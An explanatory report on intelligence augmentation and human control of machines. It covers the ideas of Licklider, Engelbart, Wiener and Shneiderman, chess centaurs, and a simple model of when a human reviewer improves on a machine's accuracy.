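# Intelligent augmentation and human control: can people and machines coexist with people in charge?

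## What intelligent augmentation means and what it assumes about control

Intelligent augmentation (often called "intelligence augmentation", or IA) is the use of machines to extend what people can understand, decide and do, while people still direct the work. The idea took shape in the early 1960s in the writings of two American computer pioneers, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, and has remained an alternative to building machines that replace people. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, Zhou, Paul and colleagues (2021) write that IA aims to make people smarter while artificial intelligence aims to make machines smarter, even where both use the same technology.

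Intelligent augmentation combines a claim about performance with a claim about authority. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that work with people "to outperform either one alone", and they give people the central role. Those who hope that humans and capable machines can coexist on good terms tend to rely on both claims and use the first to support the second. There is a practical reason to keep the person involved if a person with a machine does better than the machine alone, but otherwise the person's authority needs another justification.

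### One task done two ways

Automation means having a machine carry out a task that a person would otherwise do. Writing a blog post shows how this differs from augmentation. Someone working with a chatbot might ask for an outline, throw out half of it, write the opening themselves, ask for objections and then rework the draft line by line. The same person could instead give one instruction to an AI agent and get back a finished post. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no direction in between.

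Both habits are common. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers use of Claude, the company's family of AI models. It found that people made similar requests across products but exchanged different numbers of messages. In the chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article ran to 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, a product built for agent work, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

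The number of rounds is only a rough sign, because Anthropic counts a session as automated when the user contributes little or nothing beyond the request, even if the user comes back only to ask for a more casual tone. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website as augmented and 45% as automated. The trade site PPC Land gives an augmented share of 53% for February 2026. These figures probably overstate the overall share of augmentation, since use has been moving from chat towards long agent sessions.

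The choice also changes what the person does. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared workers who used AI tools with workers who did not. Those who used AI to assist them kept most of their usual way of working and sped up by 24.3%. Those who relied on it for entire tasks moved from building things to reviewing and debugging them, and slowed down by 17.7%. This move to reviewing matters more for control than either change in speed. Part of the slowdown may reflect who delegated, because less expert workers were more likely to hand over everything. Agents have also improved since 2025.

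### Why the line is hard to draw

Whether a machine automates or augments depends on whose work one looks at. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use London taxi drivers as their example in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023). Most of these drivers studied for three to four years to pass a test on the city's streets. Digital maps now give the same knowledge to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. The software automated the trained drivers' skill, but it augmented millions of people who could drive but did not know the streets by letting them do a job that had been closed to them. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber.

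Something similar happens inside a single job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) divide a data scientist's work into five steps: defining the business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting it. They call a step augmented if a person checks what the AI produced, and automated if the output goes straight into the next step unchecked. Suppose the AI drafts only the report, and the data scientist checks the draft. If the AI then takes over the analysis, she still checks only the report. Her employer saves the hours she spent on the analysis but accepts a higher chance of error.

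In a hypothetical example, if the AI gets the analysis right 90% of the time and the draft right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, both will be right about 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the draft alone. Giving the AI both steps may still be worthwhile, even if the data scientist is better at analysis. AI can therefore take over a step because it already does the adjacent ones. Demirer and colleagues find a pattern of this kind in data on real occupations and business processes, where AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps beside it. However, their model assumes that checking the report takes the same effort whether the person or the AI ran the analysis, which seems optimistic because a report is easier to check for someone who ran the analysis.

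Augmentation can also lead to automation, when people work on a task with a machine that later does it alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) describes two cases. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers spent a year with an AI system working out which traits predict a recruit's performance and removing the biased ones. The bank then let the system assess candidates without them. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining combinations that a system had found in a database of 1.7 million fragrances, after which the system generated new formulas by itself. The perfumers still enter the customer's wishes at the start and choose a formula at the end. Automating the step in between led to more augmentation in the last step, where perfumers now refine their choice with the machine, sometimes over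 hundreds of rounds.

Raisch and Krakowski expected people to keep these places at the two ends of the process, partly because a machine at that time could do only the task it was trained for. By the end of 2026 that limit has gone. A single general-purpose model can write reports, translate, build software and analyse data, and agents built on such models can work for hours without a person. Zhou and colleagues, also writing in 2021, assigned language and creative work to humans. Any argument for augmentation that depends on such a list of human tasks has to be made again, and its conclusion may differ for each kind of work.

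### Tool or partner

Supporters of augmentation disagree about whether the machine should be a tool that a person directs or a partner that a person works with. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement to the founders, Engelbart, who had in mind an apparatus under a person's control, and Licklider, who had in mind something closer to a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known defender of the tool view today. He wants designers to build "supertools", and he denies that more automation has to mean less control. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer decides what the picture will be. University of Maryland HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his framework, presents human control and computer automation as separate scales, so a designer can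 aim for high levels of both.

Whether people treat an AI system as a tool or a teammate affects who decides and who answers for the decision. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about their use of large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. When interviewees thought of the model as a tool, a person made the decision and answered for it, and the team could set fixed points for review. When they thought of it as a teammate, it became hard to say who had decided or who was responsible for a mistake. Teams that could not settle this often gave up on a system, even if they expected it to perform well. They were more comfortable with a model as a brainstorming partner, because the ideas were provisional and a person still made the final judgement. The interviews cover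 how people reason when they design a workflow, but not how carefully anyone reviews the output later.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI has become both a tool and a collaborator, but insists that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. People who see AI as a tool would rarely object to this, but they question whether human authority survives in practice once people treat the system as a member of the team.

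The tool view also has a weakness, because calling an AI agent a tool does not mean that anyone controls it. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an exchange with a researcher named Shah, who had criticised the collaboration metaphor for hiding questions of agency and accountability. Shah agreed that AI is, strictly speaking, a tool, but thought that "just a tool" may understate the practical stakes, because organisations deploy these systems as if they had agency.

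### Coexistence as a goal for society

The terms "tool" and "partner" describe how one system relates to its user. Coexistence is a goal for a whole society, in which people and capable machines share work and decisions over the long term and people keep their standing. Designing each system well does not guarantee coexistence. Even if every office in a country used AI that its staff directed, people could still lose influence over their society as employers and institutions came to need fewer of them. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

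Writers on AI risk and theorists of AI governance both use the word "coexistence". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as an enduring arrangement in which AI activity remains open to correction, restriction and replacement, which does not require treating AI systems as persons. On this account, people will review fewer individual decisions and instead govern the conditions under which machines make them. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) uses a model from ecology to propose replacing simple obedience with mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. Institutions would keep the relationship reversible. In Chakraborty's simulations, too little and too much governance both led to bad outcomes, including domination, though these results come from the equations chosen and not from observation of any society. The Japanese government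 pursues a related goal through Society 5.0, the national programme that the Cabinet Office made the purpose of its AI strategy.

### Three parts of human control

Human control is the power to set goals, judge results, and stop or reverse what a machine does. It is broader than human oversight, which means watching a system and stepping in when it makes a mistake. A person can have one part of control without the others.

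A driver using satellite navigation sets the goal by choosing the destination, and she can ignore the directions at any moment. In an unfamiliar city, however, she cannot judge whether the route is a good one. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a driver should follow directions that lead into a lake. That question is easy to answer because the driver can see the lake, but most errors are harder to see.

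At JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers set the hiring system's objectives and choose among the candidates it suggests. A manager in that position can judge the suggested candidates but has little basis for judging whether the system was right to exclude the others. A company may also be able to stop using a system without being able to reverse the change. It can switch off its assessment software in a minute, but if its experienced assessors have left, it cannot go back to hiring as it did before.

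### The five assumptions

The argument that augmentation can keep people in charge rests on five assumptions: people set the goals, a person working with the machine outperforms the machine alone, people can judge the machine's output, they keep the skill to do so, and they can take decisions back. The list is this report's own. Writers on augmentation state some of these assumptions openly and take others for granted.

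Intelligent augmentation explicitly assumed from the start that people set the goals, and the first designs of Licklider and Engelbart are the most relevant examples. This assumption is simple to apply to one scientist at one computer, but harder to apply when an employer sets the goals for software that an employee has to use, or when a short instruction leaves many choices open. Anthropic found, for example, that people who ask for a website leave much more to the model's judgement than people who ask for a translation.

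The person and machine together must also outperform the machine alone, or keeping the person involved makes the work worse. Chess is the clearest case because every game has a result. Tong's review suggests that people with AI tend to do worse than AI alone at judgements and decisions, while the combination brings gains in creating content. Where the pair does worse, accountability can still be a reason to keep a person involved, but that is a different argument and it means accepting worse work.

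People can judge a machine's output only if they have the time, the information and enough independence of mind. The best-known threat to that judgement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Another is the volume of output to review. Programmers who review the work of coding agents are the most direct case because they face both threats. The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty that also assumes people can judge the machine's output.

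Judging takes skill, and people mostly keep a skill by using it. Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving a machine to exercise it. Doctors working with diagnostic AI are a useful case because researchers can measure how well they do without it. Asking people about their own skills is less reliable. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic notes that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

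Besides an off switch, taking a decision back requires someone who notices that the decision was wrong, has the authority to recall it, and has another way to get the work done. The assumption that people can take decisions back is therefore doubtful whenever judgement or skill has been lost. Competition can undermine it even when both remain. Raisch and Krakowski describe how one company's automation pushes its rivals to automate too, to keep their costs down. A company in that position may be entitled to go back to human work but unable to afford it. The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI is largely about how often that will happen and whether anyone could still reverse it.

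## The first designs: Licklider and Engelbart, 1960 to 1963

The first of the five assumptions is that people will set the goals. The founders of intelligent augmentation took this for granted and gave little argument for it. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, included human purposes in his description of the system he wanted to improve. Neither had a machine that could do what he proposed. They were arguing about what computers should be for at a time when a scientist handed a problem to a programmer and waited for a printout.

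### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider took his central idea from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without a small wasp, the only insect that pollinates it, and the wasp's larvae live inside the fig and depend on it for food. Licklider hoped to couple people and computers this tightly, so that together they could think in ways no brain had before.

The comparison does not fit well with human control, because the wasp cannot leave the fig. Someone who depended on a computer that much could still switch it off, but would have to give up the work. Licklider presents the dependence as a strength and does not discuss this drawback.

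Licklider based his practical case on observations of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during working hours, because he could find no time-and-motion study of mental labour. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or showing an assistant how to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, and no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then a few seconds learning what he needed from them. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

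Licklider knew that his log of his own work was weak evidence about scientists in general, and he hoped that he was not typical. The log is good enough for his main point, since nobody doubted that computers could calculate and plot. He also assumed that the hours of clerical work could be separated from the decisive seconds, which is less certain. Years of plotting may have taught him to read a graph at a glance, and a scientist who had never plotted one might see less in it.

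Besides relieving people of clerical work, Licklider wanted computers to help them find out what the problem was, by trial and error, fast enough to keep up with their thinking. Computers in 1960 solved only problems that someone had worked out completely in advance, and they stopped when they reached an alternative the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of paper covered in numbers a week later, after the battle is over.

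Licklider compared the abilities of people and machines to decide how to divide the work between them. He described people as slow and error-prone but flexible, able to change their plans when something new turns up, and computers as fast and exact but limited to a few simple operations at a time. The American psychologist Paul Fitts had drawn up a well-known list of this kind in a 1951 report on air traffic control. He listed people as better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed, repetition and calculation. Licklider did not cite Fitts, but he reasoned in the same way. Such lists go out of date as machines improve, and Licklider warned that machines' capabilities were growing almost daily.

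In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the computer's contributions. They would also handle rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and display the results. It could also use statistics or game theory to make simple evaluations of possible actions. It would do what it could in diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a clearly secondary role. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, but he described a junior colleague, so Tong goes too far in calling the partnership "co-equal".

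Licklider distinguished this arrangement from two others. In older systems, the machine merely extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the initiative. In some of the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, engineers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, so the operators mainly handled what had proved infeasible to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider called these systems semi-automatic rather than symbiotic, even though people and computers worked side by side in them. On his account, a system counts as augmentation only if the machine serves the person's thinking, rather than the person filling gaps in the machine.

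### An interim with no stated end

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex technology, and thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only humans could do. He pointed to an IBM program that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

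The concession was partly tactical. Licklider wrote that it was worth granting machines eventual dominance in thinking to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, a group in which he included himself. He may have held the view less firmly than his words suggest. Still, his claims for the partnership are consistent with that view. He predicted that people with computers would do intellectual work much better than people alone, but not that they would always do it better than computers alone. Later writers, such as Zhou and colleagues, added the comparison with computers alone.

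If the partnership is temporary, people set its goals because machines cannot yet do so, and that reason weakens as machines improve. Licklider's paper gives no reason why people should keep setting the goals once machines can. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge needs a different argument, such as that people have to live with the results, or that governments and employers must be accountable for their decisions.

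Licklider conceded machines' superiority only in thinking, which seems to leave open what the thinking should be for. People could still set the goals, as a client does for a lawyer who knows the law far better than she does. But the client relies on her own sense of whether the outcome serves her, and on courts and professional bodies that can check the lawyer. People would need something similar for machines that think better than they do. Licklider expected people to evaluate the work, but he did not say who would evaluate it once they could no longer follow it.

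Licklider also left open how the interim would end. It will probably end at different times for different tasks, so a person may add a great deal to one part of a job and nothing to another. If engineers automate one more function each year, the person's share shrinks to whatever the machine cannot do yet. The symbiotic system then gradually becomes the semi-automatic kind he rejected, possibly without any change in the person's job title.

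### Engelbart's system

Engelbart was an engineer who wanted to redesign the way people solve problems. His institute and the Air Force's research office funded his study, according to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, an online guide to his work. He presented the results in a 1962 report and a shorter 1963 chapter. These publications guided the research that his team publicly demonstrated in 1968, which included linked documents and shared work on screen.

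Engelbart's *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. Four things extend people's native abilities. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language covers the concepts people use to describe the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Methodology means procedures and strategies, and training makes people able to use the other three. Engelbart treated the trained person, artifacts, language and methods as one system. On this view, anyone who can read or look up a telephone number is already augmented, and the computer is one more artifact. A better computer may therefore achieve little if people keep working as they did before.

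The system works through what Engelbart called process hierarchies. Writing a memo, for example, consists of planning it, developing the content, composing the text, producing a copy and sending it out. Each of these steps consists of smaller processes, down to single pencil strokes, and writing the memo is a small part of a larger process, such as changing a policy. Some processes happen entirely in the person, some entirely in an artifact, and many involve both.

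To show how a change low in the hierarchy can spread, he imagined a fast electric typewriter that printed an invisible code with each character. The writer could run a pencil-like reader along any line of an old draft, and the machine would type the passage out again. Easier copying would also change how people composed. They could write a first draft with their thoughts in any order, because rearranging them would take almost no effort. They could follow more complicated lines of thought and keep files that had been too much trouble to maintain, and these files would make further methods practical. Word processors later made much of this possible.

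In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart also describes the reverse experiment, in which he made a tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and writing the passage twice tired the hand. He then asked how commerce, government and careful argument would have developed if this had been the best pencil people could make. The experiment shows only that a bad tool slows down writing. Engelbart presented the larger claim, that tools for handling symbols affect how a whole culture thinks, as a hypothesis.

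In a 1956 essay, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already suggested that intelligence might amount to the power to select well from many possibilities, and that a machine could amplify this power much as an engine amplifies muscle. Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term, "intelligence amplification", because he hoped to match existing intelligence better to the problems people face, not to make people cleverer. He came to accept it on the understanding that the whole system shows more intelligence than an unaided person could, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. The difference matters for control, because Ashby's idea allows the selecting itself to move into the machine, while Engelbart's keeps the person inside the system whose intelligence grows.

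### If a machine takes over the executive process

Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for deciding which process runs when. It includes planning, selecting and supervising the other processes. When a telephone rings, picking up the receiver and saying hello are direct work, while recognising the situation and putting the steps in order are executive work. In a hard problem the executive work can take more thought than the direct work, and one person has to divide limited time and talent between them.

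Engelbart compared the arrangement to a chain of contractors. Each contractor plans, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them, and only those at the bottom produce anything. If the producers knew what to do and when to do it, the contractors could vanish and "no one would know the difference". He regarded supervision as a necessary burden, and expected significant gains even from a computer that only made the executive processes more effective, because people would then have more time for the direct work. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice about AI today, which is to let the machine produce and have the person supervise.

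Engelbart wrote about computers that help with executive work and did not propose handing all of it to them, but nothing in his scheme prevents that. Present-day coding agents already divide up a job, assign the parts and check the results, much as his contractors would. If a machine takes over the executive process, the person could still keep other roles he listed, such as goal setter, policy maker and owner. The person would then be like a shareholder who leaves managers to run the company.

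That division works badly for open-ended problems because, in Engelbart's account, people's goals and plans change as they come to understand the problem better. Whoever supervises the work has to watch for signs that the goal should change, and someone who no longer supervises will notice fewer of them. The loss may be small when the task is translating a letter. But much of the work in drawing up a pension policy is finding out what one wants, and a person who skips that work has only nominally set the goal.

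The person may also stop learning from the work. Engelbart assumed that the key decision in a complex problem comes from the person's own mind, and that everything the system does beforehand serves mainly to prepare that mind to decide. A machine that plans, supervises and delivers a solution can leave the person understanding the problem no better than before. Engelbart's definition of augmentation counts both better solutions and better understanding as gains, so such a machine would partly meet it. But it would not improve the understanding a person needs to judge the result.

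People might also end up at the bottom of the hierarchy, with a machine planning the work and assigning it to them. The freed time would then go to direct work, as Engelbart hoped, but Licklider would have called the system a humanly extended machine. In Engelbart's framework, only his stipulation that the system serves the goals of the person in it rules this out.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

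Licklider noticed that people give computers a series of steps to follow, but give each other a goal and leave the steps open. He wanted computers to accept goals too. Adapting a remark by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, he observed that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with every turn of the route written down. Travellers keep reducing the distance that remains. Licklider treated the difference between giving steps and giving goals as a problem of language between people and machines. It is also a problem of control, because a person who gives only the goal no longer chooses the steps.

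Two months later, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) appeared in *Science*. Wiener attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers (draughts) programs could already beat the person who had programmed them. They adjusted their strategy based on past games, and their moves could surprise their programmers.

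Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that they might understand it too late, like a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve this by itself, because the person also has to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's machinery runs slowly enough to watch, but the harm builds up faster than the owner learns of it.

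Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, because it acts too fast and they lack the data, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. People can state a goal loosely if they can correct the machine along the way, but otherwise the first statement has to be right. Wiener applied this to a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country does not survive.

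Licklider had also written about the mismatch in speed, but he treated it as an economic problem. He argued that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so many users should share it. Sharing spreads the cost but doesn't help any of the users follow what the computer is doing. A partnership in which the computer stops for a person's judgement at each important step would address much of Wiener's worry, though it would slow the computer down. Wiener also saw a difficulty in wanting machines to be both intelligent and obedient. He wrote that slave owners had wanted the same combination, and that a clever slave must often have ended up directing a less intelligent master.

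Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as neither a myth nor a threat to people, and as a way to hand machines the problems that ought to be theirs.

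Samuel's reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that computers have desires of their own, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having any. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener expected the trouble to come from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can write the rules for deriving them without foreseeing what they will be. Samuel's reply is harder still to apply to present-day AI models, which learn most of their behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. In Samuel's favour, Wiener's evidence in 1960 consisted of board games, invented examples and fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, and most owners of a computer at that time could stop it long before it did much harm.

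Wiener and Samuel agreed more about the source of the danger than their exchange suggests, since both blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that machines could get the upper hand and blamed "intellectual laziness" in people who misjudge what machines can do. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were attacking the computer for human failings, and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He noted that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because Wiener thought they would remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel acknowledged that this gap had since narrowed a great deal, but he still endorsed the calm conclusion and expected that the new machines would only have worried Wiener more.

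The AI researcher Stuart Russell has since revived Wiener's warning. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) recounts how he uses it to question his field's basic assumptions, including the aim of building machines that pursue objectives people have fixed in advance. Russell would prefer machines that remain uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty gives them a reason to accept correction. His proposal is meant to let people correct a badly stated purpose instead of relying on them to state it perfectly.

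### Shneiderman's two scales

For several decades, engineers mostly pictured automation and human control as a trade-off. A much-cited 1978 list by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels of automation. At the lower levels, the computer suggests an option, or acts if the person approves. Further up, it acts first and tells the person afterwards, then only if asked. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person. In the 2020 University of Maryland HCIL paper, Ben Shneiderman objects that such a list covers only cases where more automation means less human control. He argues that designs with high levels of both are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

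The separate scales also let us describe two kinds of failure. Xu calls high automation with little human control "over-automation", and the reverse "over-control". The right balance depends on the situation. An airbag has to inflate before the driver can decide anything, and Wiener's car would have benefited from automatic brakes. But when people need to learn or practise a task, a machine that does it for them keeps them from doing so.

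Shneiderman's digital camera shows that designers can add automation without reducing control, but it does not show that the two scales are independent in practice. The photographer keeps control because she sees the picture at once and can take another. If the result took a year to appear, or if only an expert could tell a good one from a bad one, more settings would not give her the same control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) turns Shneiderman's framework into a requirement that people be able to control AI systems, however autonomous the systems are. The requirement is reasonable, but it is not evidence that designers can meet it for every system.

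Shneiderman also wants people to stop describing AI systems as teammates. Tong reports that he asks designers to speak of powerful tool-like appliances and remotely operated devices instead. The word "teammate" suggests shared agency, which blurs responsibility, and it encourages designers to imitate human company rather than give users predictable results. The interviews by Vishwarupe and colleagues support this advice.

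One answer is that changing the vocabulary doesn't solve the hard problem. Tong argues that people and systems must understand each other whether the system is a tool or a teammate. The person has to know what the system is doing and why, and the system has to take in the person's knowledge, goals and corrections. Tong therefore wants people and systems to adapt to each other over time, with explanations that help both form a shared picture of the task. The point about understanding seems correct, since nobody can direct a highly automated system without some idea of how it works. But mutual adaptation could also weaken human control. Tong allows that AI systems may influence people's decisions and norms, and if working with a system changes a person's goals, it becomes harder to say that the person set them.

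Another criticism, made by Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) in *Participatory AI*, is that human-centred design treats people as end users and leaves open who should control the development of AI, and for whose benefit. They draw on projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions began in the 1970s, when computers threatened to replace or deskill trained workers. Those researchers also wanted computers to be tools that skilled workers controlled, but they thought workers could secure this only by taking part in the design. A clerk may control every setting on her screen, for example, while her employer and its supplier decide what the software is for.

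Elmqvist and colleagues accept that their remedy has limits. Training the largest general-purpose models can cost more than a billion dollars, which no workplace or community can afford. They therefore concentrate on systems that people adapt from such models for a particular school, farm or factory. Workers can help design those systems, but the companies that train the underlying models still choose the data and the values to build in.

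## Chess: when a person stopped adding to the machine

The second of the five assumptions is that a person working with a machine outperforms the machine alone. Chess has the longest record on this, because players have teamed with chess engines (programs that choose moves) in organised competition since 1998. These teams are known as centaurs, and for about a decade the best of them could beat the best engines. Engines then improved until it was hard to find anything a person added to their choice of moves.

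### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, soon to be world champion, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He then proposed that people and chess engines play as partners, because their strengths seemed opposite. Engines calculated short sequences of moves without mistakes, while grandmasters planned better over the long term.

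Kasparov tried this "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in June 1998 against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with a PC beside each player. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. He thought this was because the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, and the match could not show whether either pair was better than an engine alone, because none played without a human partner.

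The freestyle tournament of 2005 did allow that comparison. Anyone could enter on the Playchess website, with any combination of people and computers. Two versions of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. When four entrants were left, ChessBase, the chess software company behind the site, tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

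Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below some of their opponents. A player rated that far below an opponent almost never wins an ordinary game. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his higher-rated colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

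Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The better process was the amateurs' skill at getting their engines to analyze the right positions deeply. This is a reasonable account of how they won, but many people later repeated it as a general law about humans and computers. Whether it holds depends on how strong the machine is. In 2005, engines still made mistakes that a careful operator could find by comparing several engines.

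The later freestyle tournaments gave mixed results. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing alone, finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, but came sixth in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich, who had written one of the strongest engines of the time, won the event playing with his wife Iweta, an international master. Ten years later, at a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year he was still confident that a team with a good operator could beat the top machines.

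### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use engines, so their games are a good place to look at whether a person can still improve on an engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to do it. In one of his earlier games, the engines of the day recommended a line that left him a pawn ahead. He saw that the resulting endgame was a draw, because his opponent could set up a blockade. He instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

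Engines built on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions instead of following programmers' rules, left people little to add. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In another game from his final, Edwards spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he had to try something else and the game was drawn. He thought such slow manoeuvring might be the main hope people had left.

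No game in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, was won through play. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. Ten players now share the title, an outcome that Tani called "perhaps paradoxical" (*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them as draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026). The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments (*Not all draws are the same*, 2025).

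These draws are weaker evidence than they look, because both sides have a person and an engine, and nobody enters an engine alone for comparison. A person might still prevent a rare mistake. But if some people were noticeably better than others at preventing mistakes, they should win occasionally, and at the top level they no longer do.

### The condition for a person to help

A little arithmetic shows how the same person can go from helping to harming without getting any worse. Suppose the machine gives a right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, spoils a right one with probability *f*, and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. The pair is then right with probability

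*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*. The person therefore helps only if she repairs more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*r* > *af*.

A fairly good reviewer might correct half of the machine's mistakes (*r* = 0.5) and change one in twenty of its right answers to a wrong one (*f* = 0.05). The table shows her results for every 1,000 answers.

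| Machine alone right | Right answers she spoils | Wrong answers she repairs | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 100 | 860 |
| 900 | 45 | 50 | 905 |
| 980 | 49 | 10 | 941 |

She raises accuracy to 86% when the machine is right 80% of the time, but lowers it to 94.1% when the machine is right 98% of the time. She stops helping once the machine's accuracy reaches *r*/(*r* + *f*), or about 91%, where *r* is the share of its mistakes she repairs and *f* is the share of its right answers she spoils. To improve on the 98% machine while still repairing half of its mistakes, she could spoil no more than about 1% of its right answers.

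A person working with the machine can be less accurate than it is overall, but she has to know when not to override it, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

The model treats every answer as right or wrong and every mistake as equally serious, whereas someone checking for a dangerous fault might accept ten false alarms to catch one real fault. It ignores the time the reviewer spends. It also holds *f* and *r* fixed as the machine improves, which is probably wrong. The mistakes a very good machine still makes are likely to be hard for people to see too, so *r* should fall. A reviewer who learns to trust the machine will spoil fewer answers, but she may also stop looking for mistakes.

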